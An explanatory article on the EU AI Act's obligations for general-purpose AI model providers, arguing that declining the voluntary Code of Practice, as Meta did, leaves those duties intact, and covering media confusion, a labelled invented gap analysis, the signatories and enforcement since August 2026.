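# The mistaken belief that AI companies avoid the EU AI Act by not signing its Code of Practice

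## What does the law require, and where does the Code of Practice fit in?

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its parts have taken effect in stages since then. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, which can perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many products. A model's provider is the company or body that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. Since 2 August 2025, providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market have had legal duties under Chapter V.

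The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document, separate from the Act. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published it on 10 July 2025. A provider can sign the Code as a way to prove that it meets its duties under the Act. Providers that do not sign have the same duties but must prove compliance another way. Meta's refusal to sign therefore did not exempt it from the Act.

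### The duties in Articles 53 to 55

Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models in general. Its current wording, consolidated on 27 July 2026, appears in the European Commission's *Article 53*. There are four main duties:

- Write technical documentation of the model and keep it up to date. This has to cover how the provider trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found. The provider need not publish the documentation, but must hand it over on request to national authorities or to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.
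- Give information to companies that want to build the model into their own AI systems. They need enough to understand what the model can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act. Providers can still protect their trade secrets.
- Put in place a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, the provider has to detect and respect the opt-outs by which rightsholders reserve their works from text and data mining under the EU's 2019 copyright directive.
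- Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training content, using a template from the AI Office.

The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes the template for that summary as "mandatory" and the Code of Practice as "voluntary", so signatories and non-signatories must fill in the same form. Article 53 also requires providers to cooperate with the Commission and national authorities.

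Article 54 also requires providers established outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative in the Union before placing a model on the market. Many of the best-known developers are American or Chinese, so this applies to much of the industry.

Article 55 applies to models with systemic risk, the Act's most capable class. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. According to the Commission's *General FAQ* on these rules, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of it becoming clear that it will.

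Holistic AI's *Article 55* lists the extra duties, which add to those in Articles 53 and 54. The provider must evaluate the model by state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail or misbehave. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

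In the paragraphs that create these duties there is no mention of a code of practice, signed or unsigned.

### Three ways to show compliance

Codes of practice appear later, in Articles 53(4) and 55(2). The two paragraphs have almost identical wording, and each has three sentences.

Under the opening sentence, a provider "may rely on codes of practice" to demonstrate compliance with the duties until a harmonised standard is published. The word "may" makes reliance on a code optional. The word "demonstrate" limits a code's purpose to helping a provider prove that it has met duties that already exist under paragraph 1.

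The next sentence concerns harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that standards bodies adopt at the Commission's request. A provider that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", meaning that the authorities initially assume it complies, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025) described the Code as a tool to ease compliance while outside bodies develop the technical standards. The Commission's FAQ mentions only a code or alternative means as ways for model providers to show compliance, so in practice the choice has been between those two.

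Under the AI Act, providers that neither adhere to an approved code nor comply with a harmonised standard "shall demonstrate alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". A company that doesn't sign the Code therefore has to work out its own way of meeting the duties and persuade the Commission that it is good enough, for instance with a gap analysis comparing its measures with those in the Code.

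This is hard to reconcile with the idea that companies can avoid the Act by refusing to sign. Signing is optional ("may"), but a company that has not signed is still required ("shall") to demonstrate compliance. The legislators wrote the last sentence for companies that decline the Code, and it would have no purpose if those companies had no duties to comply with.

The Act also allows for there being no code. Under the original text of Article 56(9), reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, the Commission could set common rules for carrying out the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Without a code, providers would still have had those obligations, possibly with binding Commission rules on how to meet them. That would make little sense if the obligations depended on a company signing the code.

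xAI, Elon Musk's AI developer, signed only the Code's chapter on safety and security. The European Commission's official page for the Code, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, states that xAI must therefore use alternative adequate means to show that it meets the transparency and copyright obligations. On those two subjects, xAI is a non-signatory but has the same duties as the 21 companies the page lists as full signatories, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral AI.

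### What the Code is, and what it is not

The Code has three chapters. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models and correspond to duties in Article 53. The transparency chapter includes a form that providers can use to record the information the Act requires. The chapter on safety and security corresponds to Article 55 and is only for the small number of providers whose models carry systemic risk.

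Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of the Code, with more than 1,400 participants from industry, universities, civil society, rightsholders' groups and national governments. The finished text appeared ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 and about three weeks before the duties began to apply. The European Commission states in its questions and answers that the Code "does not impose obligations."

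On 1 August 2025 the Commission issued an opinion that the Code "adequately covers" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Board, which brings together the member states, also confirmed that the Code was adequate. According to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*, the Commission counted twelve commitments in the Code. It noted the lack of formal performance indicators but judged the reporting commitments sufficient for now, and it kept the right to reassess. The opinion lets providers use the Code as evidence of compliance, but it does not make the Code law for signatories or anyone else.

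The original Article 56(6) also allowed a stronger form of endorsement. The Commission could approve a code by an implementing act, a binding legal measure adopted under a set procedure, which would give the code "general validity" across the Union. Lawyers writing on LexBlog after the Code came out expected this to be the next step. The Commission does not seem to have taken it, as its page on the Code lists the finding of adequacy but no implementing act.

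The Commission can no longer approve a code of practice by implementing act. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, removed that power from Article 56(6) of the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover Articles 53 and 55, taking the Board's opinion into account, and publish the result. According to recital 41 of the final text from the Council of the European Union (2026), approval by implementing act was not strictly necessary because codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity.

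A company that signs the Code of Practice does not gain the legal presumption of conformity that a harmonised standard would bring, and it can still breach the Act. The benefits of signing are mostly practical. The Commission says it will focus on whether signatories keep to the Code, which should make supervision more predictable and reduce paperwork.

After the change, the last sentence of Articles 53(4) and 55(2) still refers to an "approved" code, although the Commission can no longer approve one. On a very literal reading, no approved code exists, and even signatories would have to show alternative adequate means of compliance. The legislators clearly did not want that result, because recital 41 also says that companies should be able to rely on codes the Commission has assessed as adequate. (The recital cites Article 54(2) for this, apparently a slip for Article 55(2), since Article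 54 is about representatives.) Recitals guide interpretation but are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. Still, the literal reading would apply the rule for non-signatories to more companies and exempt none.

The Omnibus otherwise left this part of the Act unchanged. Its list of amendments goes straight from Article 50 to Article 56, so Articles 53, 54 and 55 stand as the legislators adopted them in 2024. The duties for general-purpose models were therefore not delayed, though someone who heard in the summer of 2026 that the EU had delayed the AI Act could reasonably have assumed they were. The Omnibus did postpone the obligations for high-risk AI systems, which cover uses in sensitive areas such as employment and law enforcement as well as AI in regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028.

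### The timetable

Three dates matter for these models, all of them the second of August.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025 to any general-purpose model that a provider newly places on the EU market. The Commission has been able to enforce them, including with fines, since 2 August 2026. Providers must bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance by 2 August 2027.

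During the year between the first two dates, providers had legal duties that the Commission could not yet enforce with fines. Such duties are easy to mistake for optional ones. If a signatory had not put every commitment into practice straight after signing, the AI Office would, for that year, assume good faith, not reproach it for violating the Act, and work with it towards full compliance. Non-signatories had no such promise. So, if anything, signing brought some leniency in the first year. The Commission has undertaken to enforce all the obligations in full from 2 August 2026.

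The extension to 2027 applies to each model separately. A provider that released one model in the EU in early 2025 and another in early 2026 has until August 2027 to bring the older one into compliance, but the duties have applied to the newer one since its release. Both dates are the same whether or not the provider has signed the Code.

### What does reduce or remove the duties

A company can end up with fewer duties, or none, in several ways.

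The most complete way for a company to avoid the duties in Chapter V of the Act is to stay off the EU market, because the Act applies to providers that place models on that market, wherever they are based. The Commission reads "placing on the market" broadly, to include access through a programming interface, downloads, cloud services and building the model into an app. It also counts a provider's use of its own model for internal processes, if those processes are essential to a product or service for others or affect the rights of people in the EU. But research, development and prototyping before a model reaches the market fall outside the Act, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*.

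A company may also not be a provider, or its model may not be general-purpose. As a rough test, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text, though some models that meet this test are not general-purpose and some that fail it are. A company that fine-tunes somebody else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original, and even then it needs to document only the modification.

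Releasing a model as open source removes some of the duties. A provider that qualifies does not have to write the technical documentation, supply information to companies building on the model, or appoint an EU representative. To qualify, it must release the model free of charge under a licence that allows anyone to access, use, modify and distribute it. It must also publish the model's weights (the numerical values set during training) and information on its architecture and use. The provider must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, the most capable class, so a provider that releases one as open source has every duty in Articles 53 to 55.

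A provider whose model passes the 10^25 threshold can argue that the model poses no systemic risk, for example because it is less capable than the most advanced models. If the Commission agrees, the Article 55 duties end when it notifies the provider. If it disagrees, those duties apply from the moment the model reached the threshold. The Article 53 duties apply in either case.

For models that were on the market before August 2025, the transition postpones the duties to August 2027 without removing any of them.

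Refusing to sign the Code is not on this list. The only paragraph of Article 53 that exempts providers from any of the four main duties is the one on open-source models. Whether it applies depends on the licence, what the provider makes public and whether the model carries systemic risk, not on whether the provider has signed the Code.

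## How did Meta's refusal come to look like a way out?

Meta opposed the Code long before it had a final text. On 4 February 2025, at a Meta event in Brussels, its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, called the planned Code "unworkable and infeasible", according to Agence Europe's *Meta says future European AI Code of Practice is "infeasible"*. Kaplan also complained that it put "unnecessary hurdles" in the way of Western open-source models. When Meta refused to sign in July, the Code and the Act were in the news together, often in the same articles, and many readers would have had trouble telling them apart.

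### July 2025

The Code was late, and by early July companies were citing its absence as a reason to delay the Act. SpaceDaily reported that 46 executives, from companies including Airbus, Mistral, ASML and Mercedes-Benz, had asked for a two-year pause that would cover the duties for general-purpose models. Reuters' *Code of practice to help firms comply with AI rules may apply* (2025), published on 3 July, named Meta and Google among the companies calling for a delay. Meta would have had little reason to want a delay if it thought declining a voluntary code would free it from those duties.

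The Commission refused to move the Act's dates but was flexible about the Code's. "There is no stop the clock. There is no grace period," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists on 4 July, in the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025). The duties for general-purpose models would start in August because the legislators had written that date into the law. In the same answer, Regnier said that the Code's start was still under discussion and might be at the end of the year. When a journalist asked what it could mean to "implement" a voluntary code, he replied that the open question was when signatories wanted to commit to it. The Code might therefore start later than the law's duties, and anyone who confused the two could easily have thought that the law had been delayed until December.

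The Code came out on 10 July. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, invited all providers to sign. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade body, complained that the Commission had still not published its guidelines on whom the rules covered. The AI Office opened the Code for signature a week later (European Commission, *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice*, 2025).

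On Friday 18 July, the Commission published the missing guidelines, a 36-page document according to PPC Land. The same day, Kaplan announced on LinkedIn that Meta would not sign the Code, although the Commission had already made clear that a company could opt out of individual chapters. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that day that Microsoft would probably sign.

On 1 August the Commission released the first list of signatories. It had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI had signed only one chapter. The legal duties began to apply the next day. The list has since become shorter, and Meta is still not on it.

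### What Kaplan wrote, and what Kaplan left out

Kaplan's LinkedIn post, which the financial news service TheFly reproduced, opened with "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". Kaplan wrote that Meta had reviewed the Code carefully and would not sign it because it introduced "a number of legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Kaplan then cited the companies' letter asking for a pause and warned that the Code's "over-reach" would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe, along with European businesses that wanted to build on them.

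Kaplan did not claim that Meta was exempt from the Act. His second objection, that the Code's measures go beyond the Act, implies that the Act has requirements of its own, and those still apply to a company that refuses to sign the Code.

But Kaplan did not promise that Meta would comply by other means either, though readers could easily get that impression from the coverage. On the day of his post, MLex, a regulatory news service, told subscribers in *Meta won't sign EU AI Act code of practice for general-purpose AI* (2025) that the company "will therefore figure out its own way to comply" with the law. This correctly describes what the law requires of Meta, but the words are MLex's, not Meta's.

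In the post, Kaplan also switched from the Code to the Act without saying so. After criticising "this Code", he said that businesses and policymakers had spoken out against "this regulation", and cited the letter about stopping the clock, which was about the Act. A hurried reader could think that the Code and the regulation were the same thing, and that Meta had just declined it.

### The two objections and the replies

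Kaplan gave no example of a measure that went too far. The CCIA's criticism of the final text was similar but a little more specific. According to IAPP, CCIA policy manager Boniface de Champris called the Code overly prescriptive and outside the Act's scope, and said that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

Copyright is one example of what the objection could mean. The Act requires providers to have a policy for complying with copyright law but leaves the details to them. *The European Union's AI code of practice* (Marcelin and Apraxine, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, counts 40 measures in the Code, five of them on copyright. One of the five commits signatories to using web crawlers that obey robots.txt, a file in which a website lists what crawlers should leave alone. Articles 53 to 55 of the Act do not mention robots.txt,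 so a company that signs the Code is agreeing to something more specific than the statute.

The Commission answered that the Code imposes no obligations. Legally that is right, because no company has to sign, but it doesn't fully address the practical complaint that signatories would end up doing things the Act does not spell out. Even if Kaplan was right about all 40 measures, though, by refusing to sign Meta would avoid only whatever the Code adds to the Act, and would still have to comply with everything in the Act itself.

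The European Commission promised signatories "increased legal certainty" compared with providers that prove compliance in other ways (*General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, 2025), while Kaplan said the Code would bring more legal uncertainty. Kaplan's post gave no examples, so it is hard to judge whether he had a particular clause in mind.

Some members of the European Parliament also thought the Code created legal uncertainty, but because they found it too weak. In March 2025 Benifei, Artigas and colleagues (2025), who had negotiated the Act for the Parliament and the member states, urged the Commission in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* to reject any code that failed to protect society against systemic risks. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI Act code of practice draws 'great concern' from EU lawmakers*, reported that a cross-party group of lawmakers protested on 9 July against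 "the last-minute removal of key areas" such as public transparency, and against weaker provisions on risk. Axel Voss, a German conservative in the group, wrote after the Code was published that it still narrowed the scope of the Act.

Two others in the group, Brando Benifei and Michael McNamara, nevertheless welcomed the finished Code on 16 July and called on all providers to sign and fully implement it, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Benifei said the companies had won important concessions and so had "no excuse not to uphold the Code".

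Meta and these lawmakers both saw the Act as separate from the Code, but Meta thought the Code required more than the Act, while the lawmakers thought it required less.

The Commission responded to Meta's refusal within days. Regnier told Bloomberg that providers who do not sign "will have to demonstrate other means of compliance" and "may be exposed to more regulatory scrutiny", according to Engadget's *Meta says it won't sign the EU's AI code of practice*. The Brussels Times' *Meta will not sign EU AI code of conduct* reported that a spokesperson told Politico the Code was a "voluntary tool, but a solid benchmark". Both replies implied that Meta had to comply. A direct statement that the Act applies to Meta whether it signs or not might have helped, but neither reply, as quoted, included one.

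### How news reports mixed up the Code and the Act

Several reports made small errors about how the Code relates to the Act. The examples below come from coverage that was otherwise mostly accurate and are included only for their wording.

Some news reports gave the Code the Act's dates. On 10 July Chee (2025), reporting for Reuters, described the Code as guidance that "will apply from Aug. 2 but will only be enforced a year later". The Commission's press release of the same day has nearly the same sentence, but about the Act's rules. Nobody enforces voluntary guidance, so a reader of the Reuters version might have concluded that what applied from August was optional. Reuters was probably just shortening the explanation, as its 3 July story had correctly said that the rules for these models would become legally binding on 2 August.

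Other reports described the Code as part of the law. In its 18 July story on Microsoft and Meta, Reuters (2025) wrote, "The code is part of the AI Act." ITPro's *Meta isn't playing ball with the EU on the AI Act* also described the "voluntary guidelines" as part of the Act, and its headline presented Meta's refusal to sign the Code as a refusal to cooperate on the Act. If the Code is part of the Act and Meta has rejected the Code, it seems to follow that Meta has rejected part of the Act and that the EU allows this.

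News coverage misled readers most when it presented legal duties as the contents of the Code. The Reuters story of 18 July said that the Code's signatories "will have to publish summaries" of their training content and adopt a copyright policy. Signatories do have to do both, but so does every other provider, under Article 53 of the Act. Anyone who learned of these duties from the story would naturally suppose that a company could avoid them by not signing. Engadget wrote that the Code "bans" training on pirated material and "requires" companies to respect requests from writers and artists to leave their work out. It also said, correctly, that Meta didn't have to sign. Together, these statements made it look as if Meta had avoided a ban by refusing, but the Act itself requires providers to have a policy for respecting rightsholders' opt-outs.

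Cyber Daily's *Meta rejects EU's AI Code of Practice, refuses to sign* (21 July 2025) came closest to the misconception. It reported that Meta had refused to sign the code "outlined" in the AI Act, "which would require it to meet certain standards of regulation". On the most natural reading, the standards would bind Meta only if it signed. The article also described the Code as a voluntary framework that would "go into effect on 2 August", and reported that Kaplan had called "the legislation" overreach.

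Even so, none of these articles says outright that Meta had escaped the AI Act. The misconception is mostly implied, and a reader could form it by combining sentences that are each only slightly inaccurate. Kaplan's post doesn't justify attributing it to Meta.

Correct accounts were also available from the first day, including MLex's summary, published at 12:20 GMT on 18 July. ITPro and Engadget explained, further down in their articles, that companies that did not sign would have to show compliance another way. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, said that companies that do not follow the Code "must comply with the law nonetheless", perhaps at greater cost. Kroet's report on the first signatories said that "Meta will still need to comply with AI Act obligations", but too few people repeated this to settle the matter.

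### "Voluntary", and a year without fines

Better reporting would not have removed all the confusion, because some of it came from the arrangements themselves.

Euronews called the Code "a voluntary set of rules". The word "voluntary" was accurate, but it described only the choice of whether to use the Code, and a reader who knew of no other rules would have taken the Code to be the whole regime. The attention to signatures probably made this worse. Marcelin and Apraxine wrote that securing the signatures of all the major providers "would be an important step in implementing the AI Act". That is reasonable to say about a compliance tool, but it also makes it sound as if the Act applies to each company only once it signs.

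The Commission also could not fine anyone for the first year, although the duties applied at once to models built after 2 August 2025. CFO Dive wrongly told finance executives that these models "will have one year to comply". During that year, nothing visible would happen to a company that had refused to sign, just as if it were exempt.

A speaker in a discussion published by Tech Policy Press said the Commission had at first offered signatories that year's leniency only in private, then admitted it after press reports. The speaker saw it as pressure to sign: "If you don't sign, you'll be on the bad guys list."

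This pressure led some people to the opposite conclusion, that the Code was voluntary in name only. The law firm William Fry wrote that companies which did not sign would "face immediate legal risk", and that this raised questions about whether the Code was voluntary. According to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025), the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Wiegand wrote in *Meta opposes the EU's AI plans*, for the German technology site heise, that it was unclear what the refusal would mean for Meta's future access to the European market, although that access has never depended on signing the Code.

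## What must a provider that does not sign do instead?

A provider that does not sign must report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet its obligations under the Act, according to the European Commission's questions and answers on signing the Code. The Commission suggests a gap analysis, and the answers do not set a form or deadline for the report.

The Commission also warns that non-signatories may get more requests for information, and for access to evaluate their models, at any point in a model's life, because the AI Office will understand less about how they comply. The Office will typically need more detail from them, including about changes they make to a model after release. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) predicted that non-signatories would need gap analyses, independent evaluations and extensive documentation, and that signatories would probably face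 fewer audits.

Signatories have to do some of this work too. In its guidelines on general-purpose models, the European Commission (2025) expects every provider of a model with systemic risk to report proactively. A non-signatory can follow as much of the Code as it likes and then has to explain only the differences. Meta, for example, could adopt the measures it accepts and argue that the Act does not require the rest.

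### Signatories and non-signatories compared

A company that has signed only some chapters counts as a signatory for those chapters and a non-signatory for the others.

| | Signatory | Non-signatory |
|---|---|---|
| Duties owed | Articles 53 and 54, plus Article 55 for models with systemic risk | The same |
| Proof required | Adherence to the Code | Alternative adequate means, with a report to the AI Office explaining how they satisfy the Act |
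| Focus of supervision | Whether the provider keeps to the Code | Whether the provider's own measures satisfy the Act, possibly with more requests for information and model access |
| Treatment in the first year (to 2 August 2026) | No fines, and an assumption of good faith if the provider had not yet put every commitment into practice | No fines, but no promise of good faith either |
| Weight of commitments when the Commission sets a fine | The Commission takes Code commitments into account | No Code commitments to take into account |

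The Commission has described the good-faith treatment in two slightly different ways. In its general questions and answers, it says the AI Office "will not" treat signatories who needed more time as having broken their commitments. In its answers on signing, it says the office "will not necessarily" do so, and gives cybersecurity as an example of something that might take time. The difference had little practical effect in a year without enforcement.

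Non-signatories could also get help during the year. The guidelines invited any provider that expected difficulties to contact the AI Office and explain how and when it would comply. They also promised "particular consideration" to companies that had no model with systemic risk on the market before August 2025.

*Article 101* requires the European Commission to consider commitments made in codes of practice when it sets a fine, but does not require it to lower the fine because of them. Under the guidelines, the Commission "may" treat commitments as a mitigating factor if the provider has implemented them, so signing could reduce a fine. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a legal analysis from early 2025, suggested that signatories might even face additional penalties for breaking their commitments.

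The same analysis expected signatories to gain a presumption of conformity, but only harmonised standards give one. Signing also gives no immunity. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic, both full signatories, about safety incidents.

### An invented example of a gap analysis

A provider can depart from the Code without breaching the Act. For each difference, it has to describe what it does instead, give evidence that it does so, and explain why that satisfies the relevant article.

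In this invented example, a company called Northmere trained a language model with 3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, which is above the threshold for systemic risk, and released it in the EU in September 2026 without having signed any part of the Code. The three measures it departs from are real, and a full gap analysis would cover many more measures.

For transparency, the Code has a Model Documentation Form, which shows who may need each item of information: the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model, according to Verfassungsblog's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Northmere doesn't use the form. Instead, its training software records technical details automatically, and a website for developers explains what the model can and cannot do.

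Annexes XI and XII of the Act list the minimum contents of the documentation. As evidence, Northmere submits a table that matches every item in them to a page in its own records. In principle that should be enough, because the Act prescribes the documentation's contents but not its form.

The explanation could fail when Northmere updates the model. Suppose Northmere trains it further in November to make it better at programming. The software logs the new training run, but nobody repeats the evaluations, so the results on file describe a model that Northmere no longer offers. Article 53 requires providers to keep the documentation up to date, and the AI Office has said it will ask non-signatories about changes to their models.

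The Code's copyright chapter commits signatories to using crawlers that obey robots.txt. Northmere has no crawler and instead buys web text from a supplier. Before training, it deletes pages from sites that have opted out of text and data mining. Its evidence is the supply contract, the deletion logs and a check of 10,000 randomly chosen pages from the final dataset.

The Act requires providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and a filter could be part of one. But opt-outs cover copying a work as well as training on it, and the supplier had copied the pages before Northmere deleted them. Northmere's explanation leaves out that first copy unless the company can show that the supplier respected opt-outs when it collected the text. The filter might also miss opt-outs expressed in a machine-readable form other than robots.txt.

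Measure 8.1 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter has providers allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, risk support and monitoring, and risk assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) analyses this measure and includes a detailed checklist that a non-signatory could also use to find gaps in its own allocation.

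Northmere has 60 employees. It gives the first three responsibilities to its chief scientist and hires an outside auditor once a year for the fourth, checking that its risk management works. Its evidence is the auditor's contract and the minutes of the meetings where it decided to release the model. Article 55 requires Northmere to assess and mitigate systemic risks but does not specify how to divide the work, so a small company can reasonably argue that it needs a simpler structure.

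The chief scientist both builds the model and decides whether its risks are acceptable. If the auditor first visits in March, Northmere will have had a model on the market for six months before anyone independent checks that decision. The AI Office might accept the structure and still find that Northmere has not shown its risk assessment was sound.

The Code requires providers of models with systemic risk to allow external evaluators, which was one of its more controversial provisions. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that the field is still developing and that evaluators' methods may at first be inconsistent. It plans to take this into account in enforcement, and it makes no distinction here between signatories and non-signatories.

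### Who has signed, and who has not

On 9 September 2026 the European Commission's list had 21 full signatories. The better-known ones were Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Mistral AI and Cohere. The other thirteen were ServiceNow, WRITER, Aleph Alpha, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Pleias, LINAGORA, Domyn, Almawave, Fastweb, Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta.

The list of signatories changes over time. On 4 August 2025 the European Commission (2025) also listed Re-AuditIA and Virtuo Turing, which are no longer on it. There is no deadline for signing, and a signatory may withdraw at any time.

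Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an encyclopedia article, also names the Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek as non-signatories, and none of them was on the September list. Not signing does not show that these companies are breaking the law.

xAI, which signed only the safety and security chapter, is in both groups. For transparency and copyright it has to do what Northmere does in the example: describe its own documentation and copyright policy, and explain how they satisfy Article 53. Its signature on the safety chapter does not help with that, because a provider that opts out of a chapter loses the benefits of the Code "in that respect".

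When the Code came out, it was unclear whether a company could sign in this way. Verfassungsblog pointed out that the Act mentions partial adherence only for providers without systemic-risk models, who may limit themselves to the Article 53 part. xAI instead left out the Article 53 part, and the Commission accepted this and listed xAI separately.

The evidence is mixed on whether companies that sign are more open about their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on what they disclose, found that signatories scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories. That average counts xAI as a signatory, although xAI had a low score and had not signed the transparency chapter. The Code appeared midway through the study, and the researchers thought EU policy had so far had minimal impact on transparency.

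*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for the German public sector, found almost no difference in transparency between signatories' models, which averaged 27.6, and the others, which averaged 26.3. Non-signatories were more open about training data and about computing and energy use. *MÖVE* suggested this was because more of them release their models' weights, which tends to involve publishing other details as well.

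Neither study measures compliance with the Act, because providers give much of the required documentation only to the authorities or to companies building on their models. Still, based on these results, the AI Office has little reason to assume that a company that has not signed is secretive.

### Is the Code voluntary only in name?

The law firm William Fry doubted that companies had a real choice, and not only because of the legal risk to non-signatories in the first year. Its lawyers Barry Scannell and Leo Moore also saw the copyright chapter as a sign that the Code had become a "quasi-regulatory framework", according to Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories*. An earlier draft had asked only for reasonable efforts to avoid sources that infringe copyright, while the final text required developers to exclude such sites. (The drafters had also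 dropped a proposed check on copyrighted data from third parties, so the chapter did not become stricter throughout.)

The Code remains a yardstick now that the first year is over. The think tank interface called it "more or less a manual for compliance" that shows how the Commission will probably interpret the Act. To do a gap analysis, a company that has rejected the Code must still go through it and account for the differences. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to discuss how to apply the Code consistently.

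Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, concluded in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office expects companies to have signed the Code or to be "complying with its three chapters another way". If so, the Office expects more than the Act requires, because non-signatories must comply with Articles 53 and 55 but not with the chapters of the Code.

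The legal argument on the other side is strong, however. Articles 53(4) and 55(2) let providers demonstrate compliance by other adequate means, so the Commission would struggle to justify rejecting a company's measures simply because they differ from the Code's.

Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider for infringing the Act, failing to answer a request for information properly, not carrying out measures the Commission has requested, or refusing access to a model. Departing from the Code is not a ground for a fine. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the provider its preliminary findings and hear its response. The provider can challenge a fine in the Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

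The critics' case was stronger before July 2026, because the Commission could then give a code "general validity". *The AI Act's GPAI Code* compared this to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers that never signed it. On that reading, the Commission could have made the Code binding on Meta. Under *Article 56* as amended, the Commission can still adopt common rules in place of an inadequate code, but those rules would also apply to signatories.

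The Code is legally voluntary, but a company that does not sign it has more work to do and less certainty that it complies with the Act. The Act does not define "adequate", and the Commission, which has already endorsed the Code, is the first to decide whether an alternative is adequate.

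## What has happened since enforcement began in August 2026?

On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the duties that had applied to new general-purpose models for a year. By early December it had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 companies, but there were no reports of a fine. The press has named two of the recipients, OpenAI and Anthropic, and both have signed the Code.

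### What the Commission can now do

The Commission's powers over model providers come from four articles of the Act, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, summarised for the German site KIberblick:

- Article 91 lets it request documents and information.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it.
- Article 93 lets it order a provider to meet its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU.
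- Article 101 lets it fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters are, and refusing a request for information is enough for a fine. Companies usually get a warning first. If a company ignores one request, the Commission can send another, and the company risks a fine if it ignores that too, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

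Before ordering measures under Article 93, the Commission will normally hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments during this dialogue, the Commission can make them binding. A company that refused to sign the voluntary Code could therefore still end up with binding commitments.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for a model's source code, its weights and access to the infrastructure that hosts it, up to everything the provider's own employees can use. It can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is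 a risk of serious damage and the provider appears to have infringed the Act.

The Commission must give a provider at least 21 days to reply to the preliminary findings before fining it. The regulation that sets this minimum doesn't mention codes of practice, so signatories and non-signatories face the same procedure.

### How large a fine could be

The percentage applies to turnover in the preceding financial year. Meta's revenue in 2025 was about $201 billion, so the 3% ceiling is about $6 billion. Its revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was $56.31 billion, a third more than a year earlier, according to PPC Land. Four quarters like that would total about $225 billion and raise the ceiling to about $6.8 billion.

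For a company with a turnover of €100 million, 3% is €3 million, so the ceiling is the fixed €15 million, or 15% of its turnover. The two limits are equal at a turnover of €500 million. Below that, the lower a company's turnover, the larger the maximum fine is as a share of it.

The maximum fine is the same whether or not a company has signed the Code, and Article 101 requires any actual fine to be proportionate.

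### The first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Each was titled "Simple request for information", according to Mätzler.

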